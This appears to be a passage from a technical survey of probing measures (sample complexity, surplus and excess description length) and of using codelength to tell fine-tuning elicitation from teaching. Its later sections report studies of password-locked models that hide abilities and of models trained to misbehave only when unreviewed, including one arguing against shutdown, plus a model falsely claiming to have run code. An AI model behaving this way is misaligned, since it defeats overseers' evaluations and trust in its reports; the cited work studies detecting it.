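εSC(ε) = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }.

This measure is a horizontal slice of the loss-data plot. It is counted in labelled examples, which is convenient for anyone paying for labels. It also works with measures of success other than log loss, so a researcher can ask how many labels a probe needs to reach 95% accuracy.

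Sample complexity depends only on when a probe's loss first reaches the target, so it can miss differences that surplus description length captures. In the example of A and B, the researcher measures the loss after 100, 200 and 400 labels. Both probes first reach 0.2 bits at 400 labels, so their sample complexities are equal, even though the probe on A had the lower loss throughout. At a target of 0.3 bits, A needs 200 labels and B needs 400.

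### Estimating both when data run out

Both definitions refer to infinite data, but if the loss never rises as the dataset grows, a researcher needs only enough data to reach the target. Every later term in the surplus is zero. Whitney and colleagues trained probes at 10 to 20 dataset sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and repeated this with four or eight random samples and initialisations. They treated the loss as constant from each size to the next and reported the first measured size at which it was below the target as the sample complexity. They added a second, finer set of sizes around the crossing point on the part-of-speech task. The whole part-of-speech evaluation took about an hour on one GPU.

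If the probe has not reached the target when the labels run out, the researcher can only put lower bounds on the surplus and the sample complexity. The terms of the surplus are never negative, so the sum so far is a lower bound on the full sum. The sample complexity must be larger than the number of labels available. These are the results on the large datasets with a target of 0.1 nats, where ">" marks a lower bound.

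| Representation | Surplus (nats) | Sample complexity (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: CIFAR features | 260.6 | 3,395 |
| Digits: raw pixels | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Digits: VAE features | > 1,705 | > 31,936 |
| Part of speech: ELMo layer 0 | > 40,883 | > 474,838 |
| Part of speech: ELMo layer 1 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| Part of speech: ELMo layer 2 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

On the small datasets, every entry was a lower bound, such as "> 60" for the sample complexity of all three digit representations. These bounds show that the dataset is too small for the measurement, which accuracy and codelength do not show. The surplus also separates ELMo's upper layers more sharply than codelength does. Layer 2's codelength is 1.2 times layer 1's, while its surplus is 2.6 times layer 1's.

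The VAE features' smaller number in the surplus column does not show that they are better than the pixels, because it is only a lower bound. Their loss was still 0.13 at 31,936 examples, and if it levels off above the 0.1 threshold, the true surplus is infinite. No finite dataset can distinguish an infinite surplus from a very large one.

The entries without a ">" are also inexact. Each dataset size for digits is about 1.6 times the previous one, so a sample complexity of 3,395 means that the loss crossed the target between roughly 2,170 and 3,395 examples. The tables also use the target itself as the threshold, whereas Whitney and colleagues' formal procedure treats an estimate of the surplus as complete only if the measured loss has fallen to half the target, to allow for sampling error. Neither of ELMo's upper layers, with losses of 0.08 and 0.09, would pass the stricter test.

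Their guarantee on the size of the error is too loose to use. It covers losses between 0 and 1. With eight independent datasets of up to 1,000 examples each, it allows an error of about 814 in a sum that cannot exceed 1,000. Reducing the allowed error to 10 would take about 53,000 datasets, or 53 million labels. The actual error is surely far smaller, because the bound adds up the worst case at every dataset size. Researchers should judge the error from the spread between repeated runs.

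Another assumption is that more data never raises the loss. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested this on 265 tabular classification datasets. About 14% of its curves of error against dataset size were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error rose at some point or the gains did not steadily diminish. The share was 5.3% for logistic regression, the usual linear probe, and 27.9% for neural networks with hidden layers. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because only a rise in error violates the assumption. But one known kind of rise, a peak in error when the number of examples is close to the number of input features, matters for probing because a representation with 4,096 entries would put the peak at about 4,000 examples, a common size for a probing dataset.

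### Choosing the target

With a target loss, the ranking can still reverse, but it depends on the choice of target rather than the size of the dataset. In the parity example, the noisy bit ranks higher for any target above 0.47 bits, because it meets the target almost immediately while the raw string needs about 100 examples. The noisy bit never reaches a target below 0.47 bits, so its sample complexity is infinite and the raw string ranks higher. The ranking for the digits also depends on the target. If Whitney and colleagues had set it at 0.75 nats instead of 0.1, the VAE features would have met it within 60 examples, before either of the other representations.

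They argue that a target is at least chosen explicitly, whereas the size of a dataset is often accidental. For an application, the target can come from the specification. If an object detector needs to be right on 80% of video frames, the best representation is the one that reaches that accuracy with the fewest labels. For research benchmarks, they recommend training a large model on the raw inputs of the full dataset and using its held-out loss as the target. This ensures the target is achievable from the raw data, and so from any representation at least as good. A target below the ideal observer's loss would make both measures infinite for every representation.

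Neither recipe suits probing especially well. A study of how a language model encodes grammatical number has no product specification to supply a target, and the loss of a large model trained on raw text may be a target that no linear probe can reach on any layer. It is probably better to publish the loss-data curves, or the results for several targets, so that readers can see where the ranking changes.

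### The learning algorithm still matters

Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures still depend on the probe and on how the researcher trains it. Changing the probe can change the ranking at a given dataset size. For example, in the 2025 study *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the probes that learn how much weight to give each token needed a minimum amount of training data before they reached the best average score.

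As a remedy, Whitney and colleagues suggest that future work combine several learning algorithms. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) do this for codelength in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*. As the labels arrive, they train many probes, from linear ones to networks with seven hidden layers, and encode each label with a weighted mixture of the probes' predictions. The weights shift towards probes that have been predicting well, and the code allows a small probability of switching probes at every step. For simple models, Li and colleagues prove that the extra codelength from not knowing the best sequence of probes in advance grows only logarithmically with the number of labels, but neural networks do not meet the conditions of the proof.

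The best choice changed with the amount of data. On a set of medical images, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear probe on pretrained features after about 150,000 examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adjusting the pretrained network became worthwhile only after about 800,000. With switching, the researcher does not have to choose one probe, but the result is still a codelength for a particular number of labels. The same mixture could serve as the learning algorithm in a surplus description length, but the computation would take longer.

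### When a small dataset is all there is

Whitney and colleagues accept that if only a fixed set of data will ever exist, held-out performance at that size may be a reasonable measure. The scores of two probes trained on few examples can still differ by chance. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the researcher runs a pilot study, then uses a bound from learning theory to find how many training examples would keep the error below half the gap between the two probes' scores. For linear probes on vectors with 4,096 entries, limiting the error in accuracy to 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples.

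That figure comes from a miscount. Zhu and colleagues multiply the number of weights by the 2³² values each can take, but the number of possible probes is 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights. With the correct count, even 65,536 examples give no guarantee. In their case studies, the recommended sizes still gave at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the method may be useful as a rule of thumb. It does not show whether the curves cross at a larger size.

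When AI systems are monitored for rare misbehaviour, few labelled examples of it are available. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trains probes on one to ten examples of the target behaviour, with or without a large number of ordinary examples. For the five best probes, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised the AUROC for detecting spam by 0.045 on average. On a test of honesty, using 340 ordinary examples raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. A sample complexity here would therefore have to state how many examples of each class it counts.

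Tyagi and Heimersheim did not hold back any positive examples for tuning, because a team with so few could not spare them. Such a team also could not measure its loss-data curve accurately enough to tell whether it had reached a target, so it would have to use the curve from a similar concept with more labels.

Checkervarty (2026) investigated how far one concept's learning curve can stand in for another's in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. The probes detected high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. They were trained on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. Checkervarty fitted a smooth curve to each probe's AUROC and read off the *half-gain size*, the number of examples that brings half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 for each of the first two concepts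 and 164 for instruction-following. The order of the concepts stayed the same on four probed models and on real conversations, so a curve measured on one model seems to be a fair guide to the same concept's curve on another model, but not to a different concept's curve.

The instruction probes needed more data because their examples were varied. Replies can fail to follow an instruction in several ways, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a supplied document, and the test data covered six of them. Within a single kind of conversation, the half-gain size was only 7 to 11 examples for all three concepts. But training on one kind of high-stakes situation helped the probe recognise the others, while training on one kind of instruction failure helped much less with the rest. Whitney and colleagues describe their measures as properties of the data distribution, not of a particular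 sample. The researcher decides which kinds of example the distribution contains, so a sample complexity for "instruction-following" applies only to the mixture used to measure it.

A half-gain size is relative to where each curve starts and ends, so it needs no target, but it can make a poor probe look efficient. A probe that improves only a little may reach half of its gain early. When the generating models received only a definition of instruction-following and one contrasting example, the probes averaged an AUROC of just 0.71 after 590 conversations. With a target of 0.9, the epsilon sample complexity would be "more than 590".

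## Excess description length: applying codelength to fine-tuning

The methods so far train a probe on a frozen model's representations. Fine-tuning instead continues training the model itself on examples of a task so that it does the task better. The model may improve because it already had the ability and the examples only brought it out, which researchers call *elicitation*, or because the examples *taught* it something new.

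The difference matters for safety testing because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that a model doesn't show when prompted. Performance before fine-tuning can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one, because both produce the same score. Clever prompting doesn't always reveal a hidden ability either. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which tested models trained to hide abilities unless given a password, only fine-tuning brought out the ability to write code.

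Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike propose to count the bits. Their measure, introduced in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, estimates how much information about a task fine-tuning moves from the training labels into the model:

EDL = Σ log2(1 / p(y | x)) − n × Ltest.

The sum runs over the n training labels, and p is the model's prediction for each label just before it trains on that label, so the sum is the prequential codelength. Ltest is the final model's average loss on new examples. Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to take few bits relative to the improvement it brings, and teaching to take many.

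### Computing it from a training log

1. During the first pass through the data, record the log loss on each batch before the model updates on it. The total over all labels is the codelength. Training software usually reports an average loss per label in nats, so multiply it by the number of labels in the batch and divide by 0.693 to get bits.
2. Continue training for as many further passes as the task needs. The codelength doesn't change, because Alice has already sent every label and Bob can repeat the later passes on his own copy.
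3. Measure the final model's average loss on a test set, multiply it by n and subtract the result from the codelength.

The procedure differs from the block-by-block code for probes in two ways. A single model trains continuously instead of being retrained from scratch for each block. Alice also encodes the first labels with the pretrained model's predictions instead of at the uniform rate, so labels for a task the model can already do take few bits from the start.

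Suppose a model's loss in a first pass through 1,000 yes-or-no labels falls just as the probe's loss on representation A did, giving a codelength of 310 bits. If its test loss is then 0.2 bits per label, the excess is 310 − 1,000 × 0.2 = 110 bits. If two more passes reduce the test loss to 0.15, the excess rises to 160 bits. If the researcher trains too long and the test loss climbs to 0.35, the excess is −40 bits.

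Any error in the test loss is also multiplied by n, the number of training examples. If the loss varies by about 1 bit from one example to the next, a test set of 1,000 examples gives the average to within about 0.03 bits. With 10,000 training examples, this becomes an error of about 300 bits in the excess. The test set should therefore be at least about as large as the training set.

Surplus description length subtracts the best achievable loss instead, which nobody knows for a language model on a real task. If that loss were 0.1 bits per label in the example, the surplus over the 1,000 labels would be 210 bits, compared with an excess of 110 bits. Excess description length has a different drawback. Because it subtracts the model's own final loss, a model that stops learning early gets a smaller excess, which can look like elicitation.

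### What the theorems guarantee

Each label is new to the model when Alice encodes it, so the expected excess is a sum of n gaps, each equal to the expected loss of an intermediate model minus that of the final model. Donoway and colleagues call a training algorithm *population-monotonic* if no update raises the expected loss on new examples. Each gap is then nonnegative on average, so the expected excess is also nonnegative.

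The condition is plausible for a first pass with a small learning rate. Later passes reuse examples, and an update that lowers the loss on a reused example may raise it on new ones, as in the −40-bit case. The usual protection is to stop training when the loss on a separate validation set stops falling.

Under another theorem, excess description length converges to surplus description length as the data grow, provided that the final model's loss approaches the best achievable one. The proof shows only that the difference per example goes to zero, so the totals can still differ. Suppose that after i examples the model's loss is 1/√i bits above the best achievable. After a single pass through 10,000 examples, the surplus is about 200 bits and the excess about 100. After a million examples, they are about 2,000 and 1,000. The difference per example shrinks from 0.01 bits to 0.001, but the excess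 stays at about half the surplus however much data is added.

The excess also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose a model's loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0. At a high learning rate this might take 100 examples, for an excess of 50 bits. At a tenth of that rate it might take 1,000, for an excess of 500 bits, although the two final models predict equally well. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they extract information. But it means no fixed number of bits can separate elicitation from teaching. Runs can be compared fairly only if they use the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

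### Which way the generalisation bound runs

Donoway and colleagues also relate the excess to how much the model improves. Write L0 for the expected loss before fine-tuning, Lavg for its average over the first pass and Lfinal for the expected loss at the end. Then

L0 − Lfinal = (L0 − Lavg) + EDL / n.

The paper describes excess description length (EDL) as an upper bound on the improvement, but the excess per example, EDL / n, is a lower bound. Under population-monotonic training, L0 − Lavg can't be negative, so EDL / n is at most the total improvement, L0 − Lfinal. In the example, L0 is 1 bit, Lavg is 0.31 and Lfinal is 0.2, so the model improves by 0.8 bits per label, while the excess per label is only 0.11. Elsewhere the paper narrows the claim to the part of the improvement from Lavg to Lfinal, but EDL / n equals that part by definition.

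The total excess does give an upper bound. The first of the n gaps is L0 − Lfinal itself, and the others are not negative on average, so

EDL / n ≤ L0 − Lfinal ≤ EDL,

with each quantity taken in expectation. In the example this reads 0.11 ≤ 0.8 ≤ 110, which is too wide to say much about how far a model will improve.

The equation shows what a small excess means. If a model learns everything it is going to learn from the first ten of 1,000 examples, Lavg is close to Lfinal and the excess per example is close to zero, however large the improvement. Donoway and colleagues attribute L0 − Lavg to early training, before substantial learning occurs, but for a quick learner that difference accounts for nearly all of the improvement. A large improvement with a small excess is therefore a sign that the model learned quickly. Concluding that it already had the ability requires a further argument.

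### What the toy models predict

The further argument comes from a set of simplified learners, each isolating one effect.

In the simplest case, a model trains on random labels and its excess description length is zero. The codelength due to learning is also zero for a representation with no trace of the concept. The excess stays at zero even if the model memorises the labels, because they don't help it predict new examples. This result assumes that the model starts out well calibrated. A pretrained model that is confident and often wrong might start with a loss of 1.5 bits on random yes-or-no labels. It can reduce that loss to 1 bit by learning to give even odds, which produces a positive excess.

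The model of elicitation is a learner that gives equal probability to eight rules, such as eight ways of responding to the same kind of question. Each rule gives a different answer to the first training question, so encoding the correct answer takes log2 8 = 3 bits. Only one rule fits that answer, so the learner predicts every later answer correctly. The total excess stays at 3 bits however many examples follow, and the excess per example falls as examples are added.

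Donoway and colleagues add that a single label can provide more information about the rule than the label's entropy, which is true of individual labels but not on average. Suppose the answers are yes or no and only one of the eight rules gives "yes". A "yes" takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the rule, while a "no" takes 0.19 bits and eliminates one rule out of eight. The average is 0.54 bits, which equals the label's entropy. The mutual information between a label and a rule can never exceed the entropy of the label.

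A large gain on rare inputs can look small on average. If fine-tuning teaches a rule that saves 1 bit on 5% of inputs, the average loss falls by only 0.05 bits per example. An evaluator could therefore see a small excess description length and miss a dangerous ability that few test questions involve.

For teaching, the toy task consists of K separate concepts. Each example shows one concept chosen at random, and one example is enough to learn it, which saves Δ bits on every later example of that concept. After n examples the model still lacks a share of about e^(−n/K) of the concepts, and the expected excess is

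EDL = Δ × [K − (K + n) × e^(−n/K)].

The table gives the values for 100 concepts worth 1 bit each.

| Examples | Concepts still missing | Excess (bits) | Excess per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 61% | 9 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 37% | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 17% | 53 | 0.30 |
| 519 | 0.6% | 97 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 100 | 0.10 |

Donoway and colleagues propose that a rise and then a fall in excess description length per example indicates teaching, while a steady fall indicates elicitation. They associate the peak with the approach to full coverage of the concepts, which takes 519 examples on average for 100 concepts. But their formula puts the peak much earlier, at 1.79 × K examples for K concepts, or 179 examples for 100 concepts.

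The formula applies beyond tasks with separate parts, to any model whose loss falls exponentially during a single pass, with K as the number of examples over which the loss decays. The excess per example rises and then falls as the dataset grows, so the signatures of teaching and elicitation can be parts of the same curve, sampled at different dataset sizes. Suppose a latent ability surfaces with K = 20. The excess per example then peaks at about 36 examples. A researcher whose smallest dataset has 50 examples sees only the fall and concludes that fine-tuning elicited the ability. At a lower learning rate, K might be 200, and the same researcher would see a rise and conclude that fine-tuning taught it.

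Learning the output format temporarily raises the excess early in training. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" must learn the phrase as well as the arithmetic. Suppose the phrase takes 5 bits per answer at first and decays over 5 examples, while the arithmetic takes 2 bits and decays over 1,000. Applying the formula to each part and adding the results gives an excess per example of 1.5 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 200 and 0.61 after 1,790. Anyone who stopped at 200 would see the excess fall and mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand. In this example, scoring only the arithmetic gives 0.01, 0.18 and 0.60 bits at the same points, so the excess rises steadily.

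### Training a handful of parameters

The first experiments counted parameters instead of bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained small, randomly chosen sets of parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models they recovered. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve fitted the share recovered as a function of the number of parameters trained, across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

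A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits. Since the choice of parameters can be reproduced from the random seed, 1,600 bits are enough to specify the change that closes up to half of the gap. The number of bits needed may be lower, because better-chosen parameters might do the same with fewer.

The experiments show that very little information separates the pretrained model from a much better one, but not that the ability was there beforehand. A few hundred bits could select a skill the model already has or fix its answer format, and either would close part of the gap. The gap is measured relative to full fine-tuning, so recovering 95% of it gives no evidence about an ability that full fine-tuning also fails to produce. The 2025 paper offers only "a potential route to distinguish elicitation from teaching".

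The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method, as Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a short list of numbers on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and used fixed random matrices to spread those numbers over the whole network. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 76% of the problems before training.

| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
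|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for each correct answer. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate given solutions, which worked best with at least a million parameters. So for the same model and task, parameter count makes the ability look latent under reinforcement learning and much less so under supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces the model to absorb the incidental wording of each solution, whereas a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt. Excess description length has the same weakness on worked solutions, because learning any consistent habit of style in them lowers the test loss and so counts as absorbed information.

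The size of the gap is uncertain too. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues use a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from earlier work. The model reached 91.8% with 13 parameters trained on harder problems. The untrained score is 12 points higher than in the first experiment, although the model is the same, so the difference presumably comes from the prompt or the scoring. These may also account for some of the 15 points that 13 parameters gained in the first experiment.

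### Measuring the bits directly

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies excess description length to real fine-tuning runs, on tasks from arithmetic and reading comprehension to multi-step reasoning. Elicitation required orders of magnitude fewer bits than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a single example containing a few bits was enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum performance.

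The theory paper previews these kinds of experiment on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion. Shuffling the labels brought the excess close to zero, as the first toy model predicts. In the most convincing test, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, so they knew the ability was present. A later task that uses the skill then looked like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The result also suggests a continuous scale between elicitation and teaching, on which a model that had half learned multiplication would presumably fall somewhere in the middle. The measure gives no natural point at which to divide the two.

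Donoway and colleagues also divide the excess by the number of trained parameters. Training a small adapter, a limited set of added weights, falls behind full fine-tuning once the excess passes roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation, or more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, the thresholds are 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching. The researchers acknowledge that no theory yet explains the two thresholds. If the thresholds measured how much a parameter can store, it would be strange for them to differ so much depending on where the ability came from. The thresholds are useful for predicting when an adapter will be too small, but less useful for deciding whether a new task involves elicitation or teaching.

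Lower loss also doesn't always bring better performance. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, although their validation loss improved. A measure based on loss would still show that the smaller models had learned something about the task, perhaps its style.

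### Tests where the answer is known

Researchers can check a test for hidden abilities by running it on models in which they have hidden an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. One demonstration without the password often recovered most of the ability on tasks with long written answers, while multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, needed a few hundred. The number of examples makes the MMLU case look much more like teaching, although the ability was already present in both cases. The two may be close when measured in bits. An answer with four equally likely options contains 2 bits, so 300 answers contain at most about 600 bits, and one long demonstration can easily contain several hundred.

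The closest later test of the few-parameter idea concerns behaviours the model is capable of but rarely shows. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses, and paired each with a well-behaved control. One copy left out obvious dangers, and another argued against being shut down. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish the copies from their controls. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each pair on 450 blatant examples of the misbehaviour, without that system prompt, while updating a random fraction of the parameters. When 5% of the parameters were updated, all five copies adopted their own misbehaviour more strongly than their controls did. With too few parameters neither model learned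 anything, and with too many the controls caught up.

The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it never ran, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Updating 5% of an adapter recovered 64% of the false claims that training the whole adapter produced, and 0% of the other two behaviours. Safety training could explain part of this difference, since it presumably makes a model slower to learn anger or drug advice. The test on Gemma 3 avoids this problem because its controls were harmless. Gemma learned to express distress, a known tendency of the model, with 5% of the adapter, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to fill its replies with mentions of birds.

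Kane and colleagues compare models, or behaviours, under identical training, so they don't need an absolute threshold in bits or parameters. But the fraction that separated them best varied, from 3–10% for most of the planted behaviours to 10–50% for leaving tasks unfinished, so an auditor would have to try several. The auditor would also have to guess the behaviour to write examples of it. Kane and colleagues report no false alarm or miss rates, and no comparison with other methods in a realistic audit. Their results support the idea that latent tendencies are quick to learn, but they scored the behaviour with a language model and didn't compute codelengths, so they didn't test excess description length itself.

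## Whether codelength ranks layers, models and tasks differently from accuracy

Codelength takes more work to compute than accuracy, so it is worth computing only where it leads to different conclusions. The most complete evidence comes from Voita and Titov, who measured both on ELMo. The two measures rank ELMo's layers almost identically, but they differ on random labels at its bottom layer and on which linguistic tasks are easiest. The difference on tasks comes mostly from how the compression ratio is calculated.

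### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov trained probes to predict either the real part-of-speech tags of words in newspaper text or the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task. They drew the random tags in proportion to how common the real tags are. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a size at which Hewitt and Liang had found low selectivity. The test set had 56,684 words. Accuracies are in percent and prequential codelengths in kilobits.

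| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, yet the random tags take 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Layer 0 gives each word a fixed vector, which is enough for a probe to memorise nearly all the random tags but not to determine real tags that depend on the sentence.

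Accuracy correctly shows that, after 950,028 examples, the random tags are easier to predict from layer 0 than the real tags. But the probe had to learn the random tags word by word, whereas real tags follow patterns that carry over between similar words, and codelength includes the bits spent on that learning. With far more labels, the random tags would probably have the shorter codelength too, since the final loss on them can fall lower.

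Voita and Titov repeated the test with all ten of their probe settings. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on random tags than on real ones, by 1.6 to 3.6 points. The other two, with 50 units per layer, were too small to memorise the random tags. Codelength was shorter for the real tags with every probe, at 163 to 173 kilobits against 275 to 438. On layers 1 and 2, all ten probes were also more accurate on the real tags, so accuracy and codelength ranked the two tasks the same way.

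When two layers have similar accuracy, the random seed can change which one ranks higher. With one seed, layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%, a gap of 96 test words), and with another, layer 2 was more accurate (97.48% against 97.38%, a gap of 57 words). Over five seeds, the codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart. A codelength adds up losses on nearly a million labels from ten separately trained probes, which probably averages out much of the random variation in a single probe's accuracy. Choosing the most selective probe, as Hewitt and Liang recommend, doesn't separate the layers, because their accuracies at that setting were 97.3% and 97.0%.

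### Two layers on seven tasks

Besides the artificial random task, Voita and Titov compared layers on seven real tasks, using a version of ELMo trained on a billion words. The probe receives only the vectors for one or two marked spans of a sentence. Depending on the task, it must identify the part of speech, the type of phrase, the grammatical relation between two words, the kind of named entity, the role a phrase plays relative to a verb, whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), or the relation between two nouns, such as instrument and user.

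| Task | Accuracy, layer 1 | Accuracy, layer 2 | Prequential, layer 1 | Prequential, layer 2 | Variational, layer 1 | Variational, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 97.5 | 192 | 216 | 209 | 252 |
| Phrase type | 86.4 | 85.1 | 570 | 680 | 603 | 719 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 | 92.8 | 74 | 82 | 80 | 94 |
| Named entity | 95.0 | 95.3 | 27 | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 90.2 | 212 | 245 | 228 | 272 |
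| Coreference | 92.9 | 92.2 | 51 | 55 | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| Noun relation | 75.2 | 77.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

Prequential codelength and accuracy give the same best layer on every task. If layer 0 and the first layer of the random encoder are included, there are 42 pairwise comparisons, and the two measures disagree on one. For coreference, a probe on the random layer is more accurate than one on layer 0 (90.7% against 89.9%), but its codelength is longer (65 kilobits against 60). Voita and Titov write that random contextual layers have shorter codelengths than layer 0 under both codes. That holds for the variational code on all seven tasks, and for the prequential code on every task except coreference.

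The variational code disagrees with accuracy more often. For named entities and noun relations, it is shorter on layer 1, while accuracy is higher on layer 2. For coreference, it is shorter on the random encoder than on the trained layer 2. But the variational code uses its own pruned probe, while the accuracies in the table come from the standard probe. Most of the disagreement disappears when the codelengths are compared with the pruned probe's accuracies. For named entities, these are almost the same on layer 1 (94.95%) and layer 2 (94.93%). For coreference on layer 2, the pruned probe is slightly more accurate on the random encoder than on the trained one (90.45% against 90.29%), consistent with its shorter code.

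Noun relations are the only remaining task on which codelength and accuracy favor different layers. The code is shorter on layer 1, but accuracy is higher on layer 2 (71.59% against 71.07%), a gap of about 14 of the 2,717 test items. Much of the apparent disagreement between codelength and accuracy comes from differences between two probes.

Codelength also shows differences more clearly than accuracy in percentage points. On part of speech, the trained layer 1 has an accuracy of 97.8% and a codelength of 192 kilobits, against 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the random one. Error rates give a fairer comparison, because accuracies near 100% hide large relative differences. A probe on the random layer makes 1.95 times as many errors, but its codelength is only 1.53 times as long. Across the seven tasks, the codelength ratio is clearly larger than the error ratio for phrase types (1.90 against 1.65)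 and noun relations (1.34 against 1.25), about equal for named entities, and smaller for the other four. Reporting error rates instead of accuracies therefore recovers most of the contrast without computing a codelength. Codelength's remaining advantage is its stability across seeds.

*EigenNoise* (Heidenreich and Williams, 2022) found a sharper conflict between codelength and accuracy outside ELMo. It compared purely random word vectors with vectors built from a formula based on words' frequency ranks, with no training text, on part-of-speech and named-entity tasks. With both sets frozen, the random vectors had shorter codelengths, but the formula's vectors gave higher test accuracy in five of eight comparisons, by up to nine points. This is weak evidence for a general pattern, since one of those accuracies varied by about ten points between seeds, but it shows that codelength and accuracy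 can rank representations differently when neither representation is good.

### Comparing one task with another

Layers compete on the same labels. Tasks differ in their labels, and there the ranking does change. The next table gives the results for layer 1, with the tasks in order of accuracy. The bits per item come from dividing the prequential codelength by the number of training items. (They assume kilobits of 1,024 bits, the only size that reproduces the published ratios.)

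| Task | Possible labels | Training items | Accuracy | Bits per item | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 2,070,382 | 97.8 | 0.09 | 58.8 |
| Named entity | 18 | 128,738 | 95.0 | 0.21 | 19.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 49 | 203,919 | 94.0 | 0.37 | 15.1 |
| Coreference | 2 | 207,830 | 92.9 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Semantic role | 66 | 598,983 | 91.9 | 0.36 | 16.7 |
| Phrase type | 30 | 1,851,590 | 86.4 | 0.32 | 15.6 |
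| Noun relation | 19 | 6,851 | 75.2 | 1.32 | 3.2 |

Coreference is fourth by accuracy, sixth by compression ratio and third by bits per item. Its ratio is low because it has only two possible labels. Dataset size cannot explain the difference between coreference and grammatical relations, which have almost the same number of training items. A coreference label takes fewer bits than a grammatical relation, but the uniform code takes only 1 bit for a yes-or-no label, against 5.6 bits for one of 49 relations. To reach a ratio of 15, the coreference probe would need to use only 0.07 bits per item. The ratio rises when a probe rules out labels that were never plausible, and the other tasks have dozens of these.

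Label imbalance makes coreference look easier to extract on every measure. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, report that 78.33% of the coreference test pairs are negative, so a probe that always answers "no" would be 78% accurate. If the training pairs have the same balance, a code based only on label frequencies takes 0.75 bits per item, and the compression ratio is 3.0 against that code instead of 4.0 against a uniform code.

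Voita and Titov don't report label frequencies for the other tasks, but their table still limits how correcting for imbalance could change the ranking. For coreference to overtake grammatical relations on the corrected ratio, the frequency code would have to use less than 1.1 bits to encode one of 49 relations, which is implausible. Noun relations could overtake coreference if their frequency code takes more than about 3.9 bits, out of a possible 4.2, so the correction might put coreference last.

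Dataset size also affects the ratio, as it did for representations A and B. For parts of speech on ELMo's first layer, Whitney and colleagues' codelengths give a ratio of 1.7 with 461 labels and 34 with 474,838. The same task has a ratio of 53 in the experiment with 950,028 labels. The noun-relation dataset has 6,851 items, so its ratio of 3.2 is weak evidence that noun relations are intrinsically harder to extract than parts of speech.

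*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) nevertheless replaces accuracy with compression ratios, partly to put languages with datasets of different sizes on one scale. Dividing by the uniform codelength removes the growth that comes from having more labels to send, but the share of the code used for learning still shrinks as the dataset grows.

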